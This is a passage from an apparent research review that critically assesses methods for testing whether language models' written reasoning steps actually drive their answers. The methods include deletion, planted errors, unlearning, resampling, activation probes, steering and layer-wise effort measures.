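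More likely, the software found no answer in most of the follow-up replies. o4-mini reasons in hidden tokens before it replies, and those tokens count toward its output limit. A limit large enough for a one-word answer could run out during the hidden reasoning and leave the reply empty. The software would then record a changed answer after almost every deletion and count almost no sentence as sufficient. This is a conjecture, but checking the raw replies, which Basu and Chakraborty kept, could settle it.

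Their own paper shows how much errors in the parser, the software that extracts the answer, can distort results. When the task was to sort news stories by topic, the first parser extracted words such as "world" from the middle of the reasoning as answers, so Claude Opus appeared to have 27% accuracy and a 73% necessity rate. After the researchers corrected the parser, accuracy was 86% and the necessity rate was 3.5%.

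A similar problem may affect the comparison with direct answers. In a follow-up test of three ways of asking for a direct answer, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the movie reviews each time, although it scored 79% with written reasoning. Guessing would get about half the reviews right, so a score of zero suggests that the replies contained no answer the parser could read. Basu and Chakraborty instead conclude that the model cannot answer without reasoning. Near-zero direct scores also produced the gains of 94 and 69 points used to assign Kimi and MiniMax to their modes.

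Hidden reasoning makes these tests harder to interpret. If a model has already reasoned in hidden text, the sentences it shows may be a summary for the user, and deleting them does not change the original reasoning. The model can also reason again before it answers the follow-up. Either would make the visible sentences look less necessary than the hidden ones were.

The conclusion about reinforcement learning is therefore weakly supported. Besides o4-mini, it rests on two DeepSeek models with necessity rates above 90% on GSM8K. Those rates are more believable, since a model is unlikely to get the right number by chance. But both models are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating R1's traces, so their results aren't evidence that reinforcement learning itself makes the difference.

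### Redundant steps

A sentence can also look unnecessary because another sentence contains the same information. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out with a short calculation. If a model has k separate routes to its answer, they argue, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. The necessity rate is then at most 1/k, which means

k ≤ 1 / necessity

For GPT-5.4 on movie reviews, 1/0.001 is 1,000. The inequality therefore allows at most 1,000 routes, but Basu and Chakraborty conclude that redundancy would require at least 1,000, which is absurd. Two routes satisfy the inequality and are enough for redundancy. If one sentence notes that a film is slow and another that it is dull, either can establish that the review is negative, so deleting one doesn't change the answer.

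Another of their experiments fits redundancy well. They wrote reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Compared with single-cue reviews, the necessity rate on these rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Individual sentences evidently matter more when the others don't all point to the same answer.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, demonstrates redundancy directly. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers one digit at a time. For 111 + 435, the trace includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed 511 to another number, such as 611, and recorded how often the model's next sum followed the change.

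| Altered text | Next sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The model followed the number every time the two copies agreed, but a test that altered one copy at a time would suggest that neither matters much. The same thing happened at the end of the trace, which states the final sum twice. Altering only the last statement never changed the model's answer, while altering both changed it 99.2% of the time.

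The sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score alters the earlier copies as well, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A step that duplicates sound earlier work has a necessity near zero, so its score can't exceed about 0.5. If the trace contains several altered copies, the model may follow those instead of the one intact copy, which would lower the sufficiency too.

Redundancy in this sense is common. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures the largest share of steps an experimenter can cut from the end of a correct trace without losing the right answer. This share averaged more than 60% for all four models on both GSM8K and MATH-500. It fell on harder problems but was still 46% to 85% at the highest difficulty level. A correct check of a correct answer is redundant by this definition, however carefully the model carried it out.

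Chen and colleagues tested whether a step was necessary by replacing it with an incompatible one and regenerating everything after it. On ten questions, the average necessity score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 after they pruned the traces. Some of that rise is automatic, because pruning removes low-scoring steps. Some may also have come from steps that became necessary once their duplicates were gone. If so, the earlier low scores of those steps depended on the surrounding text as well as on the steps themselves.

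### Unlearning what a step says

Deleting a fact from a trace doesn't delete it from the model, even if the fact appears only once in the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the information from the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

Suppose a model reasons that an animal has feathers, that only birds have feathers, and that the animal is therefore a bird. The researchers take one of these sentences and train the model for five rounds to make that sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable. They update only a part of the network that earlier research linked to stored facts. Then they ask the original question again and have the model answer without any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as faithful. They start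 from the original model for each sentence.

The experiment covered four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model and question set, unlearning at least one reasoning step changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations, this share was higher than when another model inserted a mistake into the reasoning trace. When the models wrote new reasoning after their answers had changed, it usually supported a different answer than before.

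Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may have another way to reach its answer and because unlearning may fail. But the method can also count too many steps. Unlearning one sentence typically changed between 0.5% and 5% of the model's answers to other questions from the same set. If the rate were 3%, general damage would have about a 14% chance of changing the answer at least once in a trace with five steps. That could explain much of the lowest results, but not rates of 60% or 70%.

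Unlearning also measures something different from the True-Thinking Score. The model gets the final question without a trace, so the test shows that the answer depends on knowledge the sentence describes, but not that the model used the sentence itself. In the first section's terms, unlearning tests whether a step is a report, while altering the text tests whether it is a cause. A sentence about feathers could accurately report why the model chose "bird" and still have no effect on that choice.

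Tutek and colleagues included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, and they note that facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. The method therefore suits recall better than long calculations. It would be hard to apply to written checks, which often consist of calculations found only in that trace.

### When the test changes the mechanism

All the tests that alter text rely on the model handling the altered trace the same way as the original. The Brown study gives a reason to doubt this. Kang, Musker and colleagues changed a number and let the model continue. In a sample of 60 continuations labeled by hand, 73.3% acknowledged the error and corrected it, often with "wait". Another 13.3% carried the error forward but still stated the right sum. In 10.0%, the model inserted a step that canceled the error, for example by adding 500 and subtracting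 325 when the problem called for 175. Only 3.3% ended with the wrong answer.

The researchers then tested whether the model had changed how it used the number. They recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, during 20 other error-free additions. They then imposed these patterns on runs where they had altered the second copy of the intermediate sum. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was not fixed. When the imposed patterns came from runs with errors, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention pattern did not by itself cause the increase.

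Kang, Musker and colleagues conclude that the model normally relies on the number but switches to another method when the number looks wrong. If they are right, getting the same answer after altering a step doesn't show that the model ignored that step in the original trace.

The switch may also be an internal check, since the model seems to detect an inconsistency and work around it before writing any marker of doubt. In another test, the researchers subtracted a direction that other work had linked to backtracking. The model then followed the altered number 56.6% of the time, again up from 21.1%. But the activations of altered numbers did not, on average, point in that direction, so the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

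These findings may not generalize far. The main result concerns one step of three-digit addition, in traces that the researchers had rewritten to a fixed format. The model can probably do such sums without writing anything, which would let it reach the answer easily without using the written steps. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and at one of them both kinds of imposed attention made the model follow the change less often. Imposing attention could also have side effects that are hard to rule out.

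### Load-bearing steps on harder problems

An error should be harder for a model to work around when the problem is close to the limit of its ability. Jia and Mu tested this with their planted errors. Changing a number led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a set of difficult multi-step arithmetic problems. Across 29 exam subjects with the same format, the rate at which false statements led to a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

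Jia and Mu describe this as a transition from decorative to load-bearing reasoning. The high figures are good evidence that the later text depends on the earlier steps. The low figures are harder to interpret given the Brown study, because the model may have used a step in its original trace and recalculated only after the researchers corrupted that step.

Their study also shows that counts of written corrections can depend heavily on the instructions for labeling them. When Gemma recovered from an error, a language model judged whether Gemma had explicitly corrected the mistake or silently ignored it. Across four versions of the judge's instructions, the share of 15,336 recoveries labeled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labeled a sample agreed almost perfectly, and they found that the judge had counted too many recoveries as self-corrections under the study's main instructions.

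In a stricter experiment, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) found that most steps are load-bearing when a model has no other way to get the answer. The researchers gave models chains of two to six lookups among invented words, so the models couldn't rely on memorized facts. They then replaced the activations at one written step with activations from a run in which that step named a different word. They counted a change only if the model gave the specific final answer that the new word implied, which rules out general damage from the replacement as an explanation.

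Replacing a step's activations succeeded for 76.9% of steps in Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activations at a random position. Editing the word in the text succeeded for 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. Part of the gap may instead come from the limits of activation replacement, which worked only 83% of the time when applied to the underlying fact in the prompt.

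These results do not support a general rule that harder problems make steps more load-bearing. In Qwen3-4B the rate hardly changed with the number of lookups, and in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. In all the tasks, each step supplies a fact the next one needs, and no step is a duplicate or a written check. A check usually repeats information already in the trace, so it would tend to score lower on the same tests even if the model had used it.

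## Whether readers can tell which steps matter

Altering the steps in a trace can show which ones matter, but it takes many runs of the model for every trace. Counting "wait" or written checks is quicker, but it assumes that a reader can recognize the important steps from their wording. Since 2025, several groups have tested this assumption by measuring the effect of each step and then checking how well the text predicts it. They usually measure the effect by resampling, which avoids the unnatural text that deletions and planted errors create.

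### How resampling works

To resample a sentence, an experimenter cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue to a final answer many times. These continuations, called rollouts, differ because the software draws tokens at random. The experimenter then cuts the trace just after the sentence, generates another set of rollouts and compares the two sets of answers. If the sentence matters, they will differ.

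In an invented example, a coat costs $90 after a 25% discount, and a model has to find the original price. The model wrongly adds 25% to 90 and writes "112.50". Its next sentence is "Wait, the discount came off the original price, not off 90." Suppose that 100 rollouts from just before this sentence turn out as follows.

| Next sentence in the rollout | Rollouts | Rollouts ending in the right answer, 120 |
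|---|---|---|
| Same point about the discount | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| Something else | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| All | 100 | 59 (59%) |

Suppose that 95% of rollouts end in 120 when the original sentence is kept. That is 36 percentage points higher than the share among all rollouts without it, and 60 points higher than the share among those in which the model wrote something else. The second difference is larger because it excludes rollouts in which the model made the same correction anyway.

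Forced answering might miss the effect of this sentence completely. If the model has to answer right after "Wait", before dividing 90 by 0.75, it may repeat 112.50, the only candidate answer in the text. The forced answer would change to 120 only after the division, so the method would attribute the whole correction to the division, even though "Wait" began it.

### The sentences that steer a trace

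Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled 20 traces from a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They picked ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They ran 100 rollouts for each sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so an average trace took about 14,400 rollouts.

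GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. These include planning, calculation, self-checking and "uncertainty management", which covers doubt, reconsidering and backtracking. The researchers then measured each sentence's counterfactual importance, which compares the answers that follow it with the answers that follow sentences of a different meaning:

importance = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of rollouts ending in answer a after a different sentence, and q(a) is the share after the original one. The result is 0 if the shares are equal and grows as they move apart. If 112.50 is the only wrong answer in the coat example, the importance of "Wait" is 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.95) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.05), or about 1.32.

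Planning and uncertainty-management sentences were more important on average than calculations or recalled facts, although calculations ranked first under forced answering. The pattern for planning and uncertainty management also appeared in a distilled Llama model. This finding supports some text hallmarks, because many researchers count changes of approach and expressions of doubt. However, self-checking sentences had low counterfactual importance.

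In one trace, similar sentences had different effects on the chance of a right answer. The problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. At sentence 9 the model wrote "Wait, is that always the case?" but then returned to 20. In sentence 12, which begins with "But wait", it proposed looking for a leading zero. Yet the chance of a right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply only at sentence 13, which begins with "Alternatively" and in which the model proposed converting the number to decimal first.

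A sentence can also have a large effect on the text that follows without improving it. In a trace that ended in a wrong answer, the model was counting how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. Near the end it wrote "Wait, but just to be thorough" and rechecked the hundreds place, which it had counted correctly, rather than the units place. This recheck raised the probability of a later sentence confirming the count by 43 percentage points, and of the sentence stating the final answer by 41.

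Bogdan and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They found that some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences. When the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7% if they chose receiver heads, and to 37.3% if they mostly chose other heads in the same layers. When they switched off 256 heads, the gap between the two conditions was only about 4 points.

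The attention evidence is weaker than the resampling evidence. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads correlated only modestly (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences, and that attention also depends on the sentence's position in the trace. Self-checking sentences received a lot of attention but had little effect on the answer, so attention is a poor substitute for measuring that effect.

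### Importance as a change in expected reward

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) opens its argument with two passages from a single trace on a geometry problem. One reads "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again," and the other reads "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Any count of hallmarks would treat them alike. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

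Their measure of importance comes from reinforcement learning, where it goes by the name of advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected reward when the model continues from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after adding step a. In the main analysis, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. The advantage of a step is Q(s, a) − V(s), which for the "Wait" in the coat example is 0.95 − 0.59 = 0.36. Unlike the measure in *Thought Anchors*, advantage also shows whether a step moves the model toward or away from its answer.

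Du and colleagues prove that advantage has a simple relation to the comparison with different steps. If π is the probability that the model would have written this step anyway, then

difference from other steps = A / (1 − π)

In the coat example this gives 0.36 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.60, as before. If the model made the same correction 99% of the time, the advantage of "Wait" would fall to 0.006, even though the answer would depend just as much on the correction. A model that reliably checks its work would therefore write checks with almost no advantage. Du and colleagues accept that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage, so a low value does not show that a check is unnecessary.

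The researchers measured advantage with 50 rollouts at each step, using 180 mathematics problems and ten responses to each. The responses came from three Qwen3 models with "thinking mode" off, and the researchers also tested the smallest model with it on. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the expected reward by more than 0.1. To reduce noise, they pooled neighboring steps when the reward stayed level between them. When they picked consequential steps using half the rollouts, the other half confirmed 97% to 99% of them.

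Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the smallest model's steps without thinking mode and about 0.5% with it. In correct responses, the types of step most often consequential were uncertainty management and self-checking without thinking mode, and calculation and uncertainty management with it. The uncertainty management result agrees with *Thought Anchors*, but the self-checking result depends on the model. Models without thinking mode write few self-checks, so that estimate is uncertain. They may also self-check mainly when something has gone wrong, which could explain the result.

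Thinking mode also raised the share of responses in which a right answer was likely at every step, from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues write that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". This goes too far, because the expected reward depends on everything the model has yet to write. Someone who is good at long division is likely to get a problem right even before they start it, but they still have to do the division.

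Another experiment shows that traces of similar length can differ greatly in how much they affect the answer. The smallest model, in thinking mode, read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. In one version, the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the writer was not in the wrong. The model reached that judgment 95% of the time when the prompt mentioned the expert and 37% of the time when it didn't. With the expert mentioned, the average number of steps fell only from 18.9 to 16.4, but the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

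### Asking a reader to find the important steps

Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could tell which steps matter. They gave the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step to four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and asked each model to estimate the step's advantage.

A judge that always answered "not consequential" would be right about 98% of the time, so accuracy is not a useful measure. The researchers used PR-AUC, which is high when a judge ranks the consequential steps above the others with few false alarms. Random ranking would score about 0.02. The labels contain noise from the rollouts, so even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6. The best judge scored 0.065 on the main problem collections and 0.080 on a separate one.

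The researchers fine-tuned the same four models on the rollout results and called the resulting models critics. Training helped, but much more for some responses than others.

| Responses | Random ranking | Trained critics | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending in a wrong answer | about 0.02 | 0.18–0.32 | 0.6 |
| Ending in a right answer | about 0.02 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.5–0.6 |

When the stronger critics ranked the steps in incorrect responses to problems from the main collections, 55% to 60% of the top 0.5% were consequential. In correct responses, the figure was 8% to 16%. Critics can therefore find the consequential steps in failed solutions reasonably well, but can hardly find them in successful ones. This matters for counting because the "aha moments" that attract the most interest occur in successful solutions.

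Part of the gap may be an artifact. In incorrect responses, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can learn to spot such steps without following the reasoning. The gap also depends on the reward. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of the model's original answers, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to chance. The two rewards are the same for a correct response, so the change comes from the incorrect ones. This suggests that a critic can more easily identify where a model settles on a wrong answer than where it loses its chance of the right one.

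Reading one trace may never be enough to tell which steps matter, because a step's advantage depends on how often the model would have written it anyway, and a single trace doesn't show that. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which fits this explanation, but a much stronger critic might still do better.

### Predicting importance from activations

If the wording is a poor guide, the activations might be a better one. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compared the two in five reasoning models. They defined importance by removing steps instead of resampling them, and looked for a small set from which the model could still reach the right answer. They used only correct traces on problems that the model couldn't solve without reasoning. They also dropped everything after the point where the model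 could first answer, so the comparison left out most late checks.

Their software removed steps one at a time, starting with the one ranked least important, and undid any removal that spoiled the result. A better ranking should leave fewer steps. One ranking used gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to the model's input at one step affects the probabilities of later tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced another after reading the trace, and a third was random. The table gives the share of steps left for MATH-500 and HARP, a larger set of mathematics problems, as a range over the five models.

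| Ranking | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 23–28% | 18–31% |
| Random | 24–32% | 22–33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32–41% | 31–43% |

Gemini's ranking did worse than a random one in all ten comparisons. The search method may be partly responsible. Gemini first discarded a batch of steps, whereas the random search tried every step separately, and the order of removal affects where such a search gets stuck. The gradients beat random ranking in nine of the ten comparisons, but only by 2 to 4 points.

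Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini, asked to classify the same steps, was right at most 60% of the time. A probe that processed each step without the preceding text scored 10 to 20 points lower than one that included it. The researchers conclude that models represent a step's importance internally and that the text alone is probably not enough to detect it.

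The second part of this conclusion doesn't follow. A model computes its activations from the question and the trace, so a probe has no other information about a particular step. Probes did about as well when the researchers ran one model's trace through a different model and used the second model's activations. So the text must contain the signal, at least for a reader that processes it in the right way. As in Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison, the probes also had training examples that the judge lacked. ModernBERT, a small text model trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison. It also did worse than the probes, but it is less capable at processing text than the models whose activations they used.

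An accuracy of 80% can also overstate how well a probe would work on a full trace, because the researchers tested the probes on equal numbers of important and removable steps and left out the steps in between. Suppose a probe were 80% accurate on both kinds of step in a trace of 1,000 steps, of which 20 are consequential, about the rate that Du and colleagues found. It would flag 16 of the 20 but also 196 of the other 980, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. The probes can therefore succeed on this test even though the critics have difficulty.

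*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that small probes can predict resampling importance with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for hundreds of rollouts per prompt. It argues that importance therefore looks like a property of the model's computation and not an artifact of the measurement. But a probe could predict importance to some extent just by recognizing the type of sentence, since planning sentences matter more than calculations on average. Bogdan and colleagues trained a probe that identified their eight sentence types from activations fairly well.

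### A cheaper measurement

Measuring importance directly may not have to cost thousands of rollouts. AttriCoT, a method that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removes one step at a time and runs the rest of the trace through the model without generating anything new. In its default form, the effect of step i on a later step j is roughly

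effect = average log P(tokens of j, with i present) − average log P(tokens of j, with i removed)

A positive value means that step i made step j more likely. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 150 runs, one for each sentence in the trace and the question.

Wei and colleagues compared these measurements with rankings by language models that read the trace. To score a ranking, they removed its top-ranked steps and measured how much less probable the later text became. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 1.4 to 2.3 times as high as the best reader for each of four models. The readers included the models that wrote the traces, but those models ranked their own steps less well than GPT-OSS-120B did. Writing a trace evidently gave a model no special ability to identify the important steps in it.

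The test favors AttriCoT because it is based on the same kind of effect that AttriCoT measures. AttriCoT measures effects on the wording of later steps, whereas resampling measures effects on the answer. Like the deletion tests behind some of the True-Thinking Scores, AttriCoT can underrate a step whose content appears elsewhere in the trace. It is useful for quickly finding steps worth resampling, but it can't replace resampling them.

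### How far type and wording go

The type of a sentence predicts its average effect. Expressions of doubt and changes of plan ranked near the top in two studies that used different models and measures, so they are better candidates for counting than arbitrary words. Type is a much weaker predictor of a single sentence's effect. Only about 0.5% of steps were consequential in thinking mode, so even if one type were five times as likely as average to be consequential, 97.5% of steps of that type would not be.

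Nikankin and colleagues tested features such as a step's length, its position, how many numbers it contains and whether it includes certain stock phrases. Each correlated only weakly with the probe's predictions. Together, they did better than chance but much worse than the probe. An attempt to sort the important steps by function was inconclusive.

Specific doubts don't always matter more than vague ones. In the geometry trace, the useful sentence named point A, but sentence 12 of the hexadecimal trace named the leading zero, the actual source of the error, and didn't help. In an Alignment Forum post about their study, Bogdan and Macar warn that an intuitive reading will often miss the most important sentences, and they give sentence 13 of the hexadecimal trace as an example. A higher rate of doubt and replanning across thousands of traces is some reason to expect more turning points, but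 a researcher still has to run the model again from a particular "wait" to find out whether it was one.

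## Internal measures of checking and effort

If readers can't reliably tell from the text which steps matter, it makes sense to look for checking in the activations. It is hard to know what to look for, because a general model working on an open-ended problem could check its work in many ways. The clearest findings come from a small model that does only one task and writes every check in the same form.

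### A check inside a small model

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with the same recipe as R1-Zero. The model tried one combination after another and wrote a verdict after each. With a target of 28, it wrote "(not 28)" after a combination that made 34 and "(this works)" after one that made 28. The prompt includes the target, so the researchers expected the model to check a result by attending back to that number.

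Thirty-three of the model's 576 attention heads gave the target at least 10% of their attention when the model reached a correct result. Switching these heads off made the model reject nearly all of its correct solutions and keep searching. Switching off just three of them had almost the same effect.

In this model, the written verdict depends on an internal comparison that researchers can locate and disable. This is unusually direct support for a process claim, but the experiment also shows how a count can mislead. With the heads disabled, the model kept writing verdicts, but they no longer depended on whether the result matched the target. Someone counting verdicts would record at least as many checks as before, and eventually more, because the search never ended.

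The mechanism was harder to isolate in a general reasoning model. Lee and colleagues gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model five worked examples in the same format and switched off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads. The model usually rejected a correct solution at first, then corrected itself with text such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It evidently had another way to check solutions, and in these cases "wait" introduced a real correction.

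The researchers don't claim to have found the whole circuit, and other ways of ranking the heads picked out different sets that also disabled checking when turned off. Checking is also unusually simple in this task, because the model only has to compare its result with a number in the prompt. To check a step in a proof, the model would need something else to compare it with, such as knowledge stored in its weights.

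### Probes for eight reasoning operations

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (September 2026), Jeong, Hwang and colleagues looked for internal counterparts of more varied reasoning. They had GPT-5 divide traces from three models into passages and label what each passage does. They then trained probes to recognize eight operations: extracting given information, translating it into symbols, splitting up the problem, recalling a formula, deducing, rearranging an expression, calculating, and stating the final answer. On a sample of 84 passages, GPT-5's label matched the human annotators' majority label 76% of the time.

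A probe could do well on this task by recognizing vocabulary. For example, passages that calculate contain many digits, and passages that state the final answer often begin with "therefore". So the researchers trained two other classifiers, one given only which words a passage contained and the other given only the passage's position in the trace. If the word-only classifier matched the probe, the probe's score would not be evidence of anything beyond word choice. The table gives the average AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

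| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The probes did better in all three models, but words alone accounted for roughly 75% to 90% of their advantage over guessing.

Jeong and colleagues also compared each passage with two others, one with similar words but a different operation and one with dissimilar words but the same operation. A probe that relied mainly on vocabulary would give the original passage and the similarly worded one close scores. The typical difference in scores favored the shared operation for all eight operations, but the evidence was unclear for recalling, rearranging and calculating.

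These controls rule out vocabulary alone as the explanation, but other features of the text could still explain the results. The word-only classifier ignores word order and everything before the passage, while the activations carry information about both. GPT-5 also assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader could recover them without the activations. The results therefore show that the activations represent what kind of passage the model is writing, but not that a different process runs for each kind.

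In the study's causal test, the researchers blocked the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, and the probe's score for the passage's operation fell on average. The score did not fall overall in a control that used passages from a Harry Potter novel, labeled as questions, responses and so on. So the representation of an operation depends on the preceding reasoning, but this test also doesn't show whether the model uses that representation.

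Checking isn't among the eight operations. GPT-5 labeled passages as "strategy validation" and "error detection", but Jeong and colleagues trained no probes for them, perhaps because there were too few examples. Qwen2.5-7B's traces contained only 61 passages of strategy validation. Qwen3-8B's contained 490, more than the 285 that split up a problem, so a probe for at least one kind of check seems feasible in that model.

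In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the existing probes recognized operations almost as well in passages with a factual error (AUC 0.955) as in passages without one (0.971). A probe for checking might likewise respond as strongly to a check that misses an error as to one that finds it.

### Steering toward surprise

Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them. Kim, Lai and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026) that reasoning models do better because their traces simulate a conversation among several perspectives.

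Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled traces on 8,262 problems for four behaviors: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, contrasting conflicting perspectives, and reconciling them. On the same problems and controlling for trace length, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to show question-and-answer exchanges than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training. It was also 21 points more likely to show shifts of perspective and 19 points more likely to show reconciliation. A similar comparison for QwQ-32B gave differences of 29 to 46 points across the four behaviors. R1 also showed the behaviors more often on harder problems.

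For the steering experiment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, called features, each active on only a few tokens. From 32,768 features of a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they chose one that responds to expressions such as "Oh!" in conversation. They added this feature's direction to the activations at every token while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown problems.

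Adding the direction raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Adding it also produced 5.8 more written checks and 0.9 more instances of backtracking per trace. Features chosen at random raised accuracy much less, though those linked to conversation did about 4 points better than the others.

The experiment shows that adding this direction makes this model better at this task, and the comparison with random features makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would do the same. It doesn't show how steering improves performance. Steering changes the text, and the text feeds into later computation. In Countdown, a model usually tests each combination it tries, so a model that keeps trying will write more checks and solve more puzzles, even if its checks are no better. The reported increase in checks also isn't adjusted for trace length.

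Kim and colleagues tried to separate the possible routes statistically. In their analysis, the four behaviors that Gandhi and colleagues had counted accounted for an effect of 0.066 and other routes for 0.228, so the counted behaviors made up only about 22% of the total. That share is uncertain because the analysis assumes that nothing else influences both the behaviors and the accuracy. Giving the steered traces to the unsteered model would be more informative. If it reached the same answers, the text alone could explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues came closer to isolating an internal effect by steering how a model used a written check without changing the check's wording.

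It is also unclear whether the model normally uses the feature this way. The feature is active on 0.016% of tokens in ordinary text, but the experimenters added it at every token. Another language model described it as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment" by summarizing sample texts in which it was active. A simpler explanation than a society of perspectives is that adding the feature makes words such as "oh" and "wait" more likely, and another attempt tends to follow these words.

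### Deep-thinking tokens

Some internal measures estimate how much work the model is doing, without using the meaning of the text. The usual estimate is the number of tokens, and some evidence supports this. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, estimate the work behind each token. They use the logit lens to get a prediction of the next token at every layer, then measure how far it is from the final layer's prediction. If p_t,l is the prediction at token t and layer l, and the model has L layers, then

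distance(t, l) = JSD(p_t,L , p_t,l)

c_t = the first layer l at which distance(t, l) ≤ 0.5

deep-thinking ratio = share of tokens for which c_t ≥ 0.85 L

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. In a model with 36 layers, a token counts as "deep-thinking" if the prediction first comes close to its final form at layer 31 or later. The prediction often settles early for words such as "and" and late for the number after an equals sign.

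The researchers tested eight model settings on four sets of mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. For each combination of model setting and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687, compared with −0.594 for token count. The correlation with deep-thinking ratio was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations, and one of the other two was strongly negative, at −0.657.

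Ranking shorter responses higher changes the correlation for token count from −0.594 to +0.594, so the ratio's advantage as a predictor is only about 0.09. Each correlation is also calculated from only five points, and averaging within groups hides most of the variation between individual responses.

Accuracy is also an odd test for a measure of effort. A student who spends the most time on the hardest exam questions will probably get more of them wrong, but that time is still a good measure of effort. The negative correlation between token counts and accuracy therefore doesn't show that token counts measure effort badly. If the ratio is higher on questions that models find easy, it may measure something closer to confidence or fluency.

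Comparing responses to the same question avoids this problem. Chen, Peng and colleagues generated 48 responses to each question and took a majority vote among the half with the highest deep-thinking ratio. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% this way, compared with 92.7% when all 48 responses voted. The difference is less than one problem out of 30, but voting with the selected half used about half as many tokens.

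The ratio came from only the first 50 tokens of each response, and using the whole response did no better, at 94.0%. A ratio taken from 50 tokens can hardly measure the total effort in a trace that runs to thousands.

### Jumps and paths in the activations

Another approach treats a trace as a path through a space with thousands of dimensions, where each point is the model's activations at one token. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measure how far the activations move between neighboring tokens. They give more weight to the layers that change the activations most and average the result over the trace.

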